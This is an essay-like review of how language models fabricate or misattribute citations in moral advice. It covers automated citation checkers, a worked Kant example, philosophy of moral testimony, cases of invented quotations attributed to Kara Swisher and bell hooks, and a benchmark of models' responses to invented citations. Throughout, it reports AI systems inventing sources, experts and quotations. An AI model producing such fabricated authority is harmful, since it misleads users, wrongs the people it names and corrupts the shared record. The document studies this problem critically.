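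Small changes to a quotation are hard to classify. The paper by Choi and colleagues opens with Isaac Newton's line about standing on the shoulders of giants, quoted as "If I have seen further than others", but the words "than others" aren't in his 1676 letter to Robert Hooke. A strict search would reject the quotation, while a lenient one would accept it because the meaning is almost the same.

Neither search would reveal that the image is centuries older than Newton. In the twelfth century, John of Salisbury credited it to Bernard of Chartres. Radu and Rocher (2026), in *Attributing and situating knowledge cannot be left to language models*, warn that careless authors credit famous figures and overlook the original source. A citation can pass both the existence and support checks and still credit the wrong person for an idea.

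As with the Voltaire line, a failed search proves a quotation false only if the search covers everything the author wrote, both in the original language and in translation. Rao and colleagues list invented quotations as a separate fault in AI answers and leave them for later research.

### One attribution from start to finish

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether it is wrong to lie to protect a friend, and it replies, "In 'On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives' (1797), Kant says that you must tell a murderer where your friend is hiding." The essay and date are real. The title comes from Thomas Kingsmill Abbott's nineteenth-century translation. Mary Gregor's 1996 translation is titled "On a Supposed Right to Lie from Philanthropy".

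Extracting and splitting this citation is easy, because it has an author, a title and a year. Looking it up is harder. Kant's original has no DOI, and a database might hold only Gregor's version, dated 1996. The three checkers would then treat the record as follows:

- CiteVerifier would find the titles about 64% similar, well short of 90%. Its web search would probably rescue the citation, because Abbott's translation is widely available online.
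- Naser's program would award 30 of the 60 points for the title, because the two titles share six of their twelve different words. It would add 20 points for the author and none for the year. The total of 50 would count as a hallucination.
- CiteAudit's rules would reject the record because the words of the title differ.

A checker should return "found", but it can do so only if it can match both titles to the same German original. Kant scholars solve this problem by citing the page numbers of the standard German edition, which many translations print in the margin, but none of the three checkers uses these numbers.

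The next step is to check whether the source supports the claim. SemanticCite removes authors' names from claims before checking them, so this one would become "You must tell a murderer where your friend is hiding". Removing the name is harmless when checking whether exercise is good for the heart, but here the question is whether Kant held the view. His essay begins by quoting an opponent, Benjamin Constant, who thought that people owe the truth only to those with a right to it. A program that ignores who is speaking could find that sentence in Kant's essay and attribute Constant's view to Kant.

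In the most relevant passage, Kant writes that everyone has a duty to be truthful in statements they cannot avoid making. That rules out lying to the murderer, but it does not require a person who can stay silent to reveal anything. The right grade is "partially supported", and the chatbot should have written that Kant forbids lying to the murderer.

If the reply also quoted Kant as calling truthfulness "a sacred unconditional command of reason", the words would match Abbott's translation but not Gregor's. A checker would need both translations, or the German, to avoid rejecting a genuine quotation.

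Even the corrected claim covers only what Kant wrote in this essay. In "The Right to Lie" (1986), the philosopher Christine Korsgaard argued that one of Kant's own tests, which asks whether everyone could act on the same principle, allows the lie. A reply that cites the essay as proof that Kantian ethics forbids the lie would present one side of a dispute as settled, and checking the reply against the essay would not reveal this error.

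### Other difficulties with moral sources

A paraphrase of a long argument is hard to check because no single passage contains the whole argument. Mill's defence of free discussion runs through a long chapter of *On Liberty*, and he states his opponents' objections before answering them. Three 500-character excerpts total about 250 words and could easily include an objection without Mill's answer.

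According to Haan, the main obstacle to better accuracy is limited access to the full text. Older philosophers such as Kant and Mill are easier to check because their works are out of copyright. Recent books on ethics are usually not free to read, so a checker may have to rely on a publisher's summary or book reviews, which can repeat the same misreading.

A checker can't look up an unnamed authority. Software can easily find phrases such as "ethicists agree" and ask for a name, but it can't test them without evidence about the whole field. Such evidence occasionally exists. In a 2020 survey of philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, no more than about 37% of respondents supported any one of the three main theories of ethics. That is enough to refute a claim that philosophers agree on utilitarianism, but surveys don't cover most practical questions, such as whether a university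 should cancel a particular talk.

### Preventing false citations

A model can also check its sources before the user sees them. Rao and colleagues tested this with urlhealth, a short program that automates the check from their audit of web addresses. It classifies each address as live, dead but archived, likely invented, or unknown. Three models could run it while answering 435 expert-written questions and replace any addresses that failed.

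| Model | Dead addresses without urlhealth | Dead addresses with urlhealth | Unknown addresses with urlhealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 10.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 20.2% |

The improvement is large, but the figures for dead addresses leave out those whose status is unknown, often because of a paywall or a block on automated visits. Rao and colleagues opened 600 of these unknown addresses in a real browser and found that 11% were dead. If that share holds for each model, roughly another 1% to 2% of all addresses are dead, which is more than the table shows. The paper also lists 1.8% of GPT-5.1's addresses as likely invented, apparently because that count includes addresses the model proposed and later dropped.

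A model also has to act on urlhealth's results. In an earlier trial, the smaller GPT-5-nano kept proposing web addresses that urlhealth had already rejected, sometimes for up to 14 rounds, and 7.5% of its final addresses still did not work.

The program doesn't test whether a page supports the claim, and it doesn't help when a reply names a philosopher without giving a link.

Rao and colleagues also propose letting models cite only pages they have opened, though they did not test this. The rule should prevent invented web addresses, because the system could copy each address from its browsing record. A model could still repeat a false quotation from a page it had opened. The rule would need to cover names as well as links, or the model could keep citing philosophers from memory.

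A model could also leave out any source in which it has low confidence. This should reduce invented citations, but it would also exclude some real but obscure works. It would do little about popular misattributions, because a model may have high confidence in them. Leaving out a source can also replace one kind of false authority with another. Instead of naming an ethicist, a model may write "many ethicists argue", which gives the reader even less to check. Developers would have to discourage both invented citations and these vague appeals.

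In instructions released in 2024, Anthropic told Claude 3.5 Sonnet to warn users that any articles, papers or books it cited might be hallucinated and to suggest double-checking them. In the 2025 version of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI more generally asks them to express uncertainty when doing so could affect what the user does. Neither rule requires the model to look up the source, and a warning works only if readers act on it, which most seldom do.

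Authors, journals and public bodies could check that cited works exist before they publish. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, 41.5% of the 94 researchers admitted copying reference entries without checking them, and 70.2% strongly supported automated checks. Because so many flags are false alarms, the results should go to the author first. An author who has read the book can usually clear one up in minutes by supplying the edition and page, while an editor would have to search for a work that may not exist.

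## What false authority does to moral judgment and shared knowledge

Someone who asks a chatbot whether to report a colleague may get a verdict, a reason for it and the name of a philosopher cited in support. If the citation is fabricated, the harm depends partly on whether people should take moral views from others, which philosophers dispute.

### Taking a moral view on someone's word

People often accept facts on someone else's word, but accepting a moral view that way can seem odd. *Moral Testimony* (Alison Hills, 2013) surveys possible explanations. There may be no moral knowledge to pass on, or testimony may be unable to pass it on. Trusting moral testimony might also damage a person's character or take the place of moral understanding.

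Hills defended the importance of understanding in a 2009 article. She imagines Eleanor, who has always enjoyed eating meat. A reliable friend tells Eleanor that it is wrong, and she believes it without thinking further. To understand why it is wrong, Eleanor would need to be able to follow an explanation, give one in her own words and reach the right conclusion about similar cases. Believing her friend doesn't give her these abilities. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Moral Testimony* (2014) compares having such a belief to knowing a physics formula without understanding why it has one constant rather than another.

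Understanding matters to Hills because she thinks good people act for the right reasons. *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass* quotes her view that a virtuous person is "her own moral compass" and doesn't merely have access to one. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* gives a Kantian version of the worry, that someone who does the right thing only because a friend said so is not acting from duty.

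The philosopher Sarah McGrath raises the problem of identifying moral experts. Anyone can test a weather forecaster by waiting to see whether it rains. To test a moral expert, people would need to know which moral answers are right, and their only guide is their own judgment, which they hoped the expert would improve.

Defenders of deference think these worries are less conclusive than they seem. The blog post *testimony and moral understanding* (2013) grants that testimony provides at most knowledge, but argues that this makes testimony less than ideal, not bad. Paulina Sliwa argued in 2012 that people rightly seek moral advice when they have reason to doubt their own judgment, for instance because their interests are at stake.

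David Enoch argued in 2014 that the risk of wronging someone else can outweigh the value of working out the answer alone. Suppose a manager deciding how to treat a colleague judges such cases correctly 60% of the time, and an ethicist does so 80% of the time. Deferring to the ethicist cuts the risk of wronging the colleague from 40% to 20%. If the manager decides alone for the sake of understanding, the colleague bears the extra risk.

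### What the person advised loses

On Hills's view, Eleanor would lack understanding even if she had relied on a real expert. When she relies on an invented one, she also misses the knowledge that a reliable friend could have given her. If a chatbot tells her that Helena Varnholt, an invented expert, proved that eating meat is wrong, her belief may be true, but the false claim gives her no reason to hold it. She loses more if the name persuades her that she doesn't need to think about the question.

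McGrath's problem makes a false authority hard to spot, because readers who can't test a moral expert's record have to rely on signs such as a university post, a well-reviewed book or the respect of other philosophers, and a model can make up all of these. Sliwa thinks advice is most useful to people who distrust their own judgment. Those people are also the most exposed to false authority, because they have already decided to discount their own doubts.

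Enoch's argument works only if the adviser is more reliable. If the ethicist doesn't exist and the verdict is no better than a coin toss, deferring raises the manager's risk of wronging the colleague from 40% to 50%. The manager will probably also feel more confident.

The manager could defer to the model itself. If its moral judgments were right 80% of the time, inventing an ethicist would not make them less reliable. But McGrath's problem applies to models too, so nobody can easily establish how often a model is right. The Americans who rated GPT-4o's moral advice slightly above a newspaper ethicist's were reporting their approval of the advice, which doesn't establish that it was accurate.

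*Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) argues that critics have treated language models mainly as dangerous tools and paid too little attention to their role as advisers. When a model's reply credits its verdict to an invented ethicist, the reader trusts someone who can't defend the advice later or take the blame for it, as a human adviser could.

### Whether a sound argument makes the citation harmless

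A defender might say that it doesn't matter who made an argument if the argument is sound. One argument for letting the university talk go ahead is that students understand their own views better when they hear them challenged. That argument is equally good whether the reply credits it to Mill, Varnholt or nobody.

One way to test this is to delete the citation and ask whether the reader still has as much reason to accept the conclusion. In at least four kinds of case, the reader has less.

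- *Reporting a fact.* Whether students understand their views better after hearing a challenge is partly a factual question. If the reply cites a study that measured this, the study supports the premise. Without it, the argument may still be valid, but the reader has less reason to accept the premise.
- *Showing that experts agree.* A short argument can't show that it has survived years of criticism, but real agreement among experts is some evidence that it has. An invented consensus discourages the reader from looking for objections.
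- *Stating a binding rule.* Whether a nurse has a professional duty to report a colleague depends on what the nursing code says. Even an excellent argument that nurses ought to report can't establish that the code requires it.
- *Telling the reader where to check.* A real book contains the qualifications and objections that a chatbot's summary leaves out. A reader who searches for an invented one finds nothing and may settle for the summary.

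The objection also depends on the argument being sound, which is what the reader is trying to find out. A reader who can't judge the argument may treat a respected source as evidence that it is sound.

Other citations are not needed to support the claims they accompany. The case for free speech is no weaker because Hall, rather than Voltaire, wrote the famous line about defending it. If a reply says that a friend would want to hear the truth, and the reader can confirm this by thinking about the friend, a false attribution does not make the decision worse.

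But a reader who is given a good argument may not use it, as the trolley experiment by Krügel and colleagues suggests. The objection holds only for readers who weigh the reasons for themselves. It also leaves out the harm to other people, since a false citation can wrong the person it names and mislead whoever finds it next.

### Bullshit and careless speech

Two accounts try to explain what is wrong with such output even when it causes no obvious harm. Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, philosophers at the University of Glasgow, argued in 2024 that ChatGPT produces bullshit. They use the word as the philosopher Harry Frankfurt did, to distinguish bullshitters, who don't care what the truth is, from liars, who try to hide it.

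The Scientific American article *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* argues against calling chatbots' false statements "hallucinations". When Macbeth sees a dagger that isn't there, his normally reliable eyesight has failed. A chatbot, the article argues, has no such faculty to fail, because it only ever produces text that sounds human. The article warns that the word "hallucination" may mislead the public, make chatbots seem like people and shift blame away from the people who build and use them.

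"ChatGPT is bullshit" distinguishes soft bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth, from hard bullshit, which also requires an intention to mislead people about what the speaker is doing. The paper is confident only that ChatGPT produces the soft kind. On its account, a chatbot is bullshitting even when what it says is true, so a correct citation of *On Liberty* has the same fault as a citation of the fabricated *The Duty to Hear*.

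Routledge (2025), in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, objects that Frankfurt's bullshitter has an ulterior motive and a chatbot has none. An actor rehearsing a script is also indifferent to whether the lines are true, but nobody calls that bullshit, so indifference alone is too broad a test. The example works less well as a defence of chatbots, because an audience knows that an actor's lines are not advice, while a reader will probably take "Varnholt proves" as a claim about a real book.

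Routledge's other objection is stronger. A compass responds only to the Earth's magnetic field, but it still helps people find north. Similarly, the most likely word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" also makes the sentence true. A compass becomes unreliable near the magnetic poles, much as Niimi found GPT-4.1 less reliable on obscure papers than on highly cited ones. Calling all of a model's output bullshit hides this difference in reliability, which readers need to know to decide what to check. In the journal article *Has the world gone botshit crazy?* (2025), Routledge adds that the label gets in the way of teaching students to use AI critically.

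Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, also think the label fits current models poorly, because developers train them partly to be truthful. They propose the term "careless speech" for answers to factual questions that seem authoritative but have at least one of seven faults:

- false or invented statements
- sources drawn mainly from one viewpoint
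- missing context
- no sign of uncertainty
- no references when the user asked for facts
- references unconnected to the text they are supposed to support
- inaccurate summaries of sources

This list covers most kinds of false authority, including inflated authority, which does not count as invention. Slater gives an example from moral philosophy in *LLMs can be harmful, even when not making stuff up*. Chatbots, like many philosophy books, say that Mill thought everyone must always do whatever has the best consequences. But in *Utilitarianism* Mill writes that some acts are desirable without being obligatory, which conflicts with that reading. Slater worries that a researcher who takes the common reading as fact will never consider the others.

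Wachter and colleagues argue that careless speech misinforms individuals immediately and harms society slowly, as majority accounts crowd out minority ones and errors spread. They concede that the slow harm is hard to measure, which makes their account hard to test. They also limit careless speech to answers to factual questions. "Should I report my colleague?" is not a factual question, but a reply to it could include a factual claim about Kant. The definition would need to cover such claims before it could apply to moral advice.

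Some researchers want the law to require the companies behind general-purpose models to reduce careless speech. According to *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (2024), their survey of EU law found that it generally imposes no duty to tell the truth, though German cases about Google's autocomplete offered some hope. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that defamation by a language model requires no new legal category, because existing law can hold a developer liable for a defective design.

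Defamation law fits cases such as ChatGPT's invented reports of sexual harassment by a law professor, which Wachter and colleagues mention. It helps much less with false authorities, because an invented ethicist such as Helena Varnholt has no reputation to lose, and a real ethicist credited with a respectable view may not have been defamed. A general duty of truth would reach too far in moral advice, since a court would be badly placed to decide whether a moral verdict is true. A narrower duty, to check that a cited source exists and contains the claim attributed to it, would avoid both problems.

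### People credited with words they never said

False quotations also affect the people they name. In May 2026 the author and filmmaker Steven Rosenbaum published *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI affects people's sense of reality. Within weeks Benjamin Mullin of *The New York Times* reported that it contained invented and misattributed quotations. A chapter on AI lies has the technology journalist Kara Swisher comparing a language model to a mirror that "reflects our own morality back at us". Swisher told Mullin she "never said that" and suggested that AI, not Rosenbaum, had made up the quotation.

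Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics education site at the University of Texas, reports that Rosenbaum had disclosed in the acknowledgments that he used ChatGPT and Claude for research, writing and editing. Readers could not tell from this disclosure which quotations were false. Rosenbaum apologised for the errors.

The invented quotation attributes to Swisher a view about AI and morality, in a style she disowned, and readers who trust her judgment may give that view extra weight. It does no obvious damage to her reputation, but she had to spend time denying it. Kant and Mill can't deny what is falsely attributed to them, and a living philosopher may never learn what a chatbot has told a stranger in a private conversation.

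### How a false source returns as evidence

A fabricated quotation, once published, can mislead people who never used a chatbot. In *A depressing fable about how ChatGPT is corroding trust in scholarship*, Carrigan describes a philosopher's book about trust that opened with a quotation attributed to the American feminist writer bell hooks, calling trust "both a personal and a political endeavour". Carrigan wanted to share the passage and looked for its source. The only match was nearly identical text on a website where ChatGPT had written imaginary answers by famous thinkers to the question "What is trust?"

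The website posted the passage in April 2023, and the book came out in 2024. Carrigan suspects that the philosopher searched for "bell hooks and trust", found the site near the top of the results and copied the passage without reading the introduction, which explained that ChatGPT had written it. How the philosopher found the passage is a guess, but the close match makes the website the likely source. The book left out the explanation that ChatGPT wrote the passage, so a later writer could cite a real book by a real philosopher for words that hooks apparently never wrote. A quick check that the source exists would only confirm that the book is real.

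Invented articles can gain credibility in a similar way. Google Scholar extracts the reference lists of the works it covers and tries to match each reference to a known document. When it finds no match, it may create an entry from the reference alone, labelled "CITATION" (Tay, 2025, *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*). Such entries are useful for real works that Google Scholar can't reach, such as old printed books. But an invented work can also get an entry, and it then collects citations as a real work would.

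Retrieval can turn one author's mistaken citation into apparent evidence that the source exists. Tay examined a nonexistent article that had 43 citations. He asked the free version of ChatGPT to find it and received a reply that the article existed, pointing to a web page that only cited it. The paid version sometimes identified the article as fake, but its answers varied with the wording of the question.

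AI did not start this problem. Some works citing the article are dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT, although Tay notes that these are poor sources and the dates may be wrong. Tay also cites research estimating that only about a fifth of authors read the works they cite. AI can speed up the process, and Zhao and colleagues estimate that there were nearly 147,000 invented references in 2025, which suggests how much material there is to copy. Other indexes, such as OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, have avoided the problem, apparently by not creating entries for works they can't match.

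False material could also get back into AI models through training. Wachter and colleagues point to the Scots edition of Wikipedia. An American teenager who didn't speak Scots wrote much of it by replacing English words one at a time. When Wachter and colleagues asked ChatGPT to answer in Scots in January 2024, it wrote English with an accent. They take this as a sign that the errors had spread, though they did not trace the answer to those pages. Tay thinks a single invented article is unlikely to have much influence this way, because it would appear too rarely in the training data.

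An AI system can cite a false authority without having invented it. Slater recalls that Google's AI Overview included advice to eat "at least one small rock per day", attributed to geologists at UC Berkeley. Both the advice and the geologists came from the satirical website *The Onion*. Few readers would follow this advice, but they could miss a more ordinary false claim about what experts recommend.

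### What an invented citation does to a model

Models also read citations in web pages they retrieve and text that users paste in. Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, tested how seven models respond to them. They paired 110,282 true and false claims about general knowledge, science, law and medicine with real or invented citations. Another model judged whether each response was factually wrong. In the table, the rise is in percentage points compared with the same kind of claim without a citation.

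| Model | Errors on true claims with an invented citation | Rise | Errors on false claims when an invented citation is added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.8% | 22.3 | Fewer |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 37.3% | 19.6 | Fewer |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.1% | 15.0 | Fewer |
| Gemma 4 31B | 22.7% | 10.2 | More |
| Phi-4 Mini | 40.6% | 3.8 | More |
| Gemma 3 4B | 24.1% | 3.7 | More |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 16.3% | 3.2 | No clear change |

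Three models' error rates on false claims fell, by between 6.5 percentage points (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 13.9 percentage points (Llama), but the same three had the largest increases in errors on true claims. If half the claims are true, Claude Haiku 4.5 makes about 4 more errors per 100 claims overall.

The three models behaved more as if a citation counted against a claim. Khurana and colleagues attribute the errors on true claims to "authority pressure", which fits badly because a model that deferred to a citation would accept the true claim it came with. Real citations also raised errors on true claims in six of the seven models, so the models were not simply reacting to fake citations. The prestige of the journal made no consistent difference.

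Khurana and colleagues also state that true claims with invented citations produced the highest error rate in every model, but their figures contradict this for two of the models. Without any citation, Gemma 3 4B was wrong on 42.2% of false claims and DeepSeek V3.2 on 19.4%, both higher than the rates in the table.

The largest effects, which came from general knowledge, are the least certain. Error rates there reached 78% on true claims with invented citations, but the "real" citations came from papers in the other three fields and had nothing to do with the claims. The judging model could not look up sources, and it may have counted some justified complaints about a citation as errors. The benchmark also contains no moral claims, and most of the models tested are small.

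### When readers stop believing citations

People can overreact to false citations too. After tracing the bell hooks passage, Carrigan no longer trusted the rest of the philosopher's book, but hoped this was unfair. The writer behind FlowingData, a site about charts and statistics, read about the Swisher quotation and decided to "probably" skip Rosenbaum's book. Ethics Unwrapped still recommends it, partly for its 22-page list of sources. But since the book contains invented quotations, the length of that list is little reassurance until someone has checked it.

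Some loss of trust is reasonable. Suppose half the claims on some subject are true, and writers can find a supporting source for 80% of the true claims but only 20% of the false ones. A reader who sees a citation should be 80% confident in the claim. Now suppose models add an invented source to half of the claims that had none. Citations would accompany 90% of the true claims and 60% of the false ones, so the reader's confidence should fall to 60%. If models invented a source for every remaining claim, citations would no longer help the reader distinguish true claims from false ones, and confidence should fall to 50%.

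In the middle case, a third of the citations are invented. A reader who checks them and keeps only the real ones can return to 80% confidence, while one who ignores all citations is left at 50% and discards two real sources for every invented one.

The number of readers who react this way is unknown. Carrigan and FlowingData's author are only two people, and both had a specific reason for doubt. People's stated trust may also differ from their behavior, as the *PaperTrail* experiment suggested.

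General distrust would give people an easy way to dismiss evidence they dislike. An official shown a genuine study that counts against a policy could suggest that AI had made it up, and few listeners would check. Such distrust would probably also hurt little-known authors most. Anyone can confirm in seconds that Mill wrote *On Liberty*, but a living ethicist with one book and no reviews looks much like an invented one such as Helena Varnholt.
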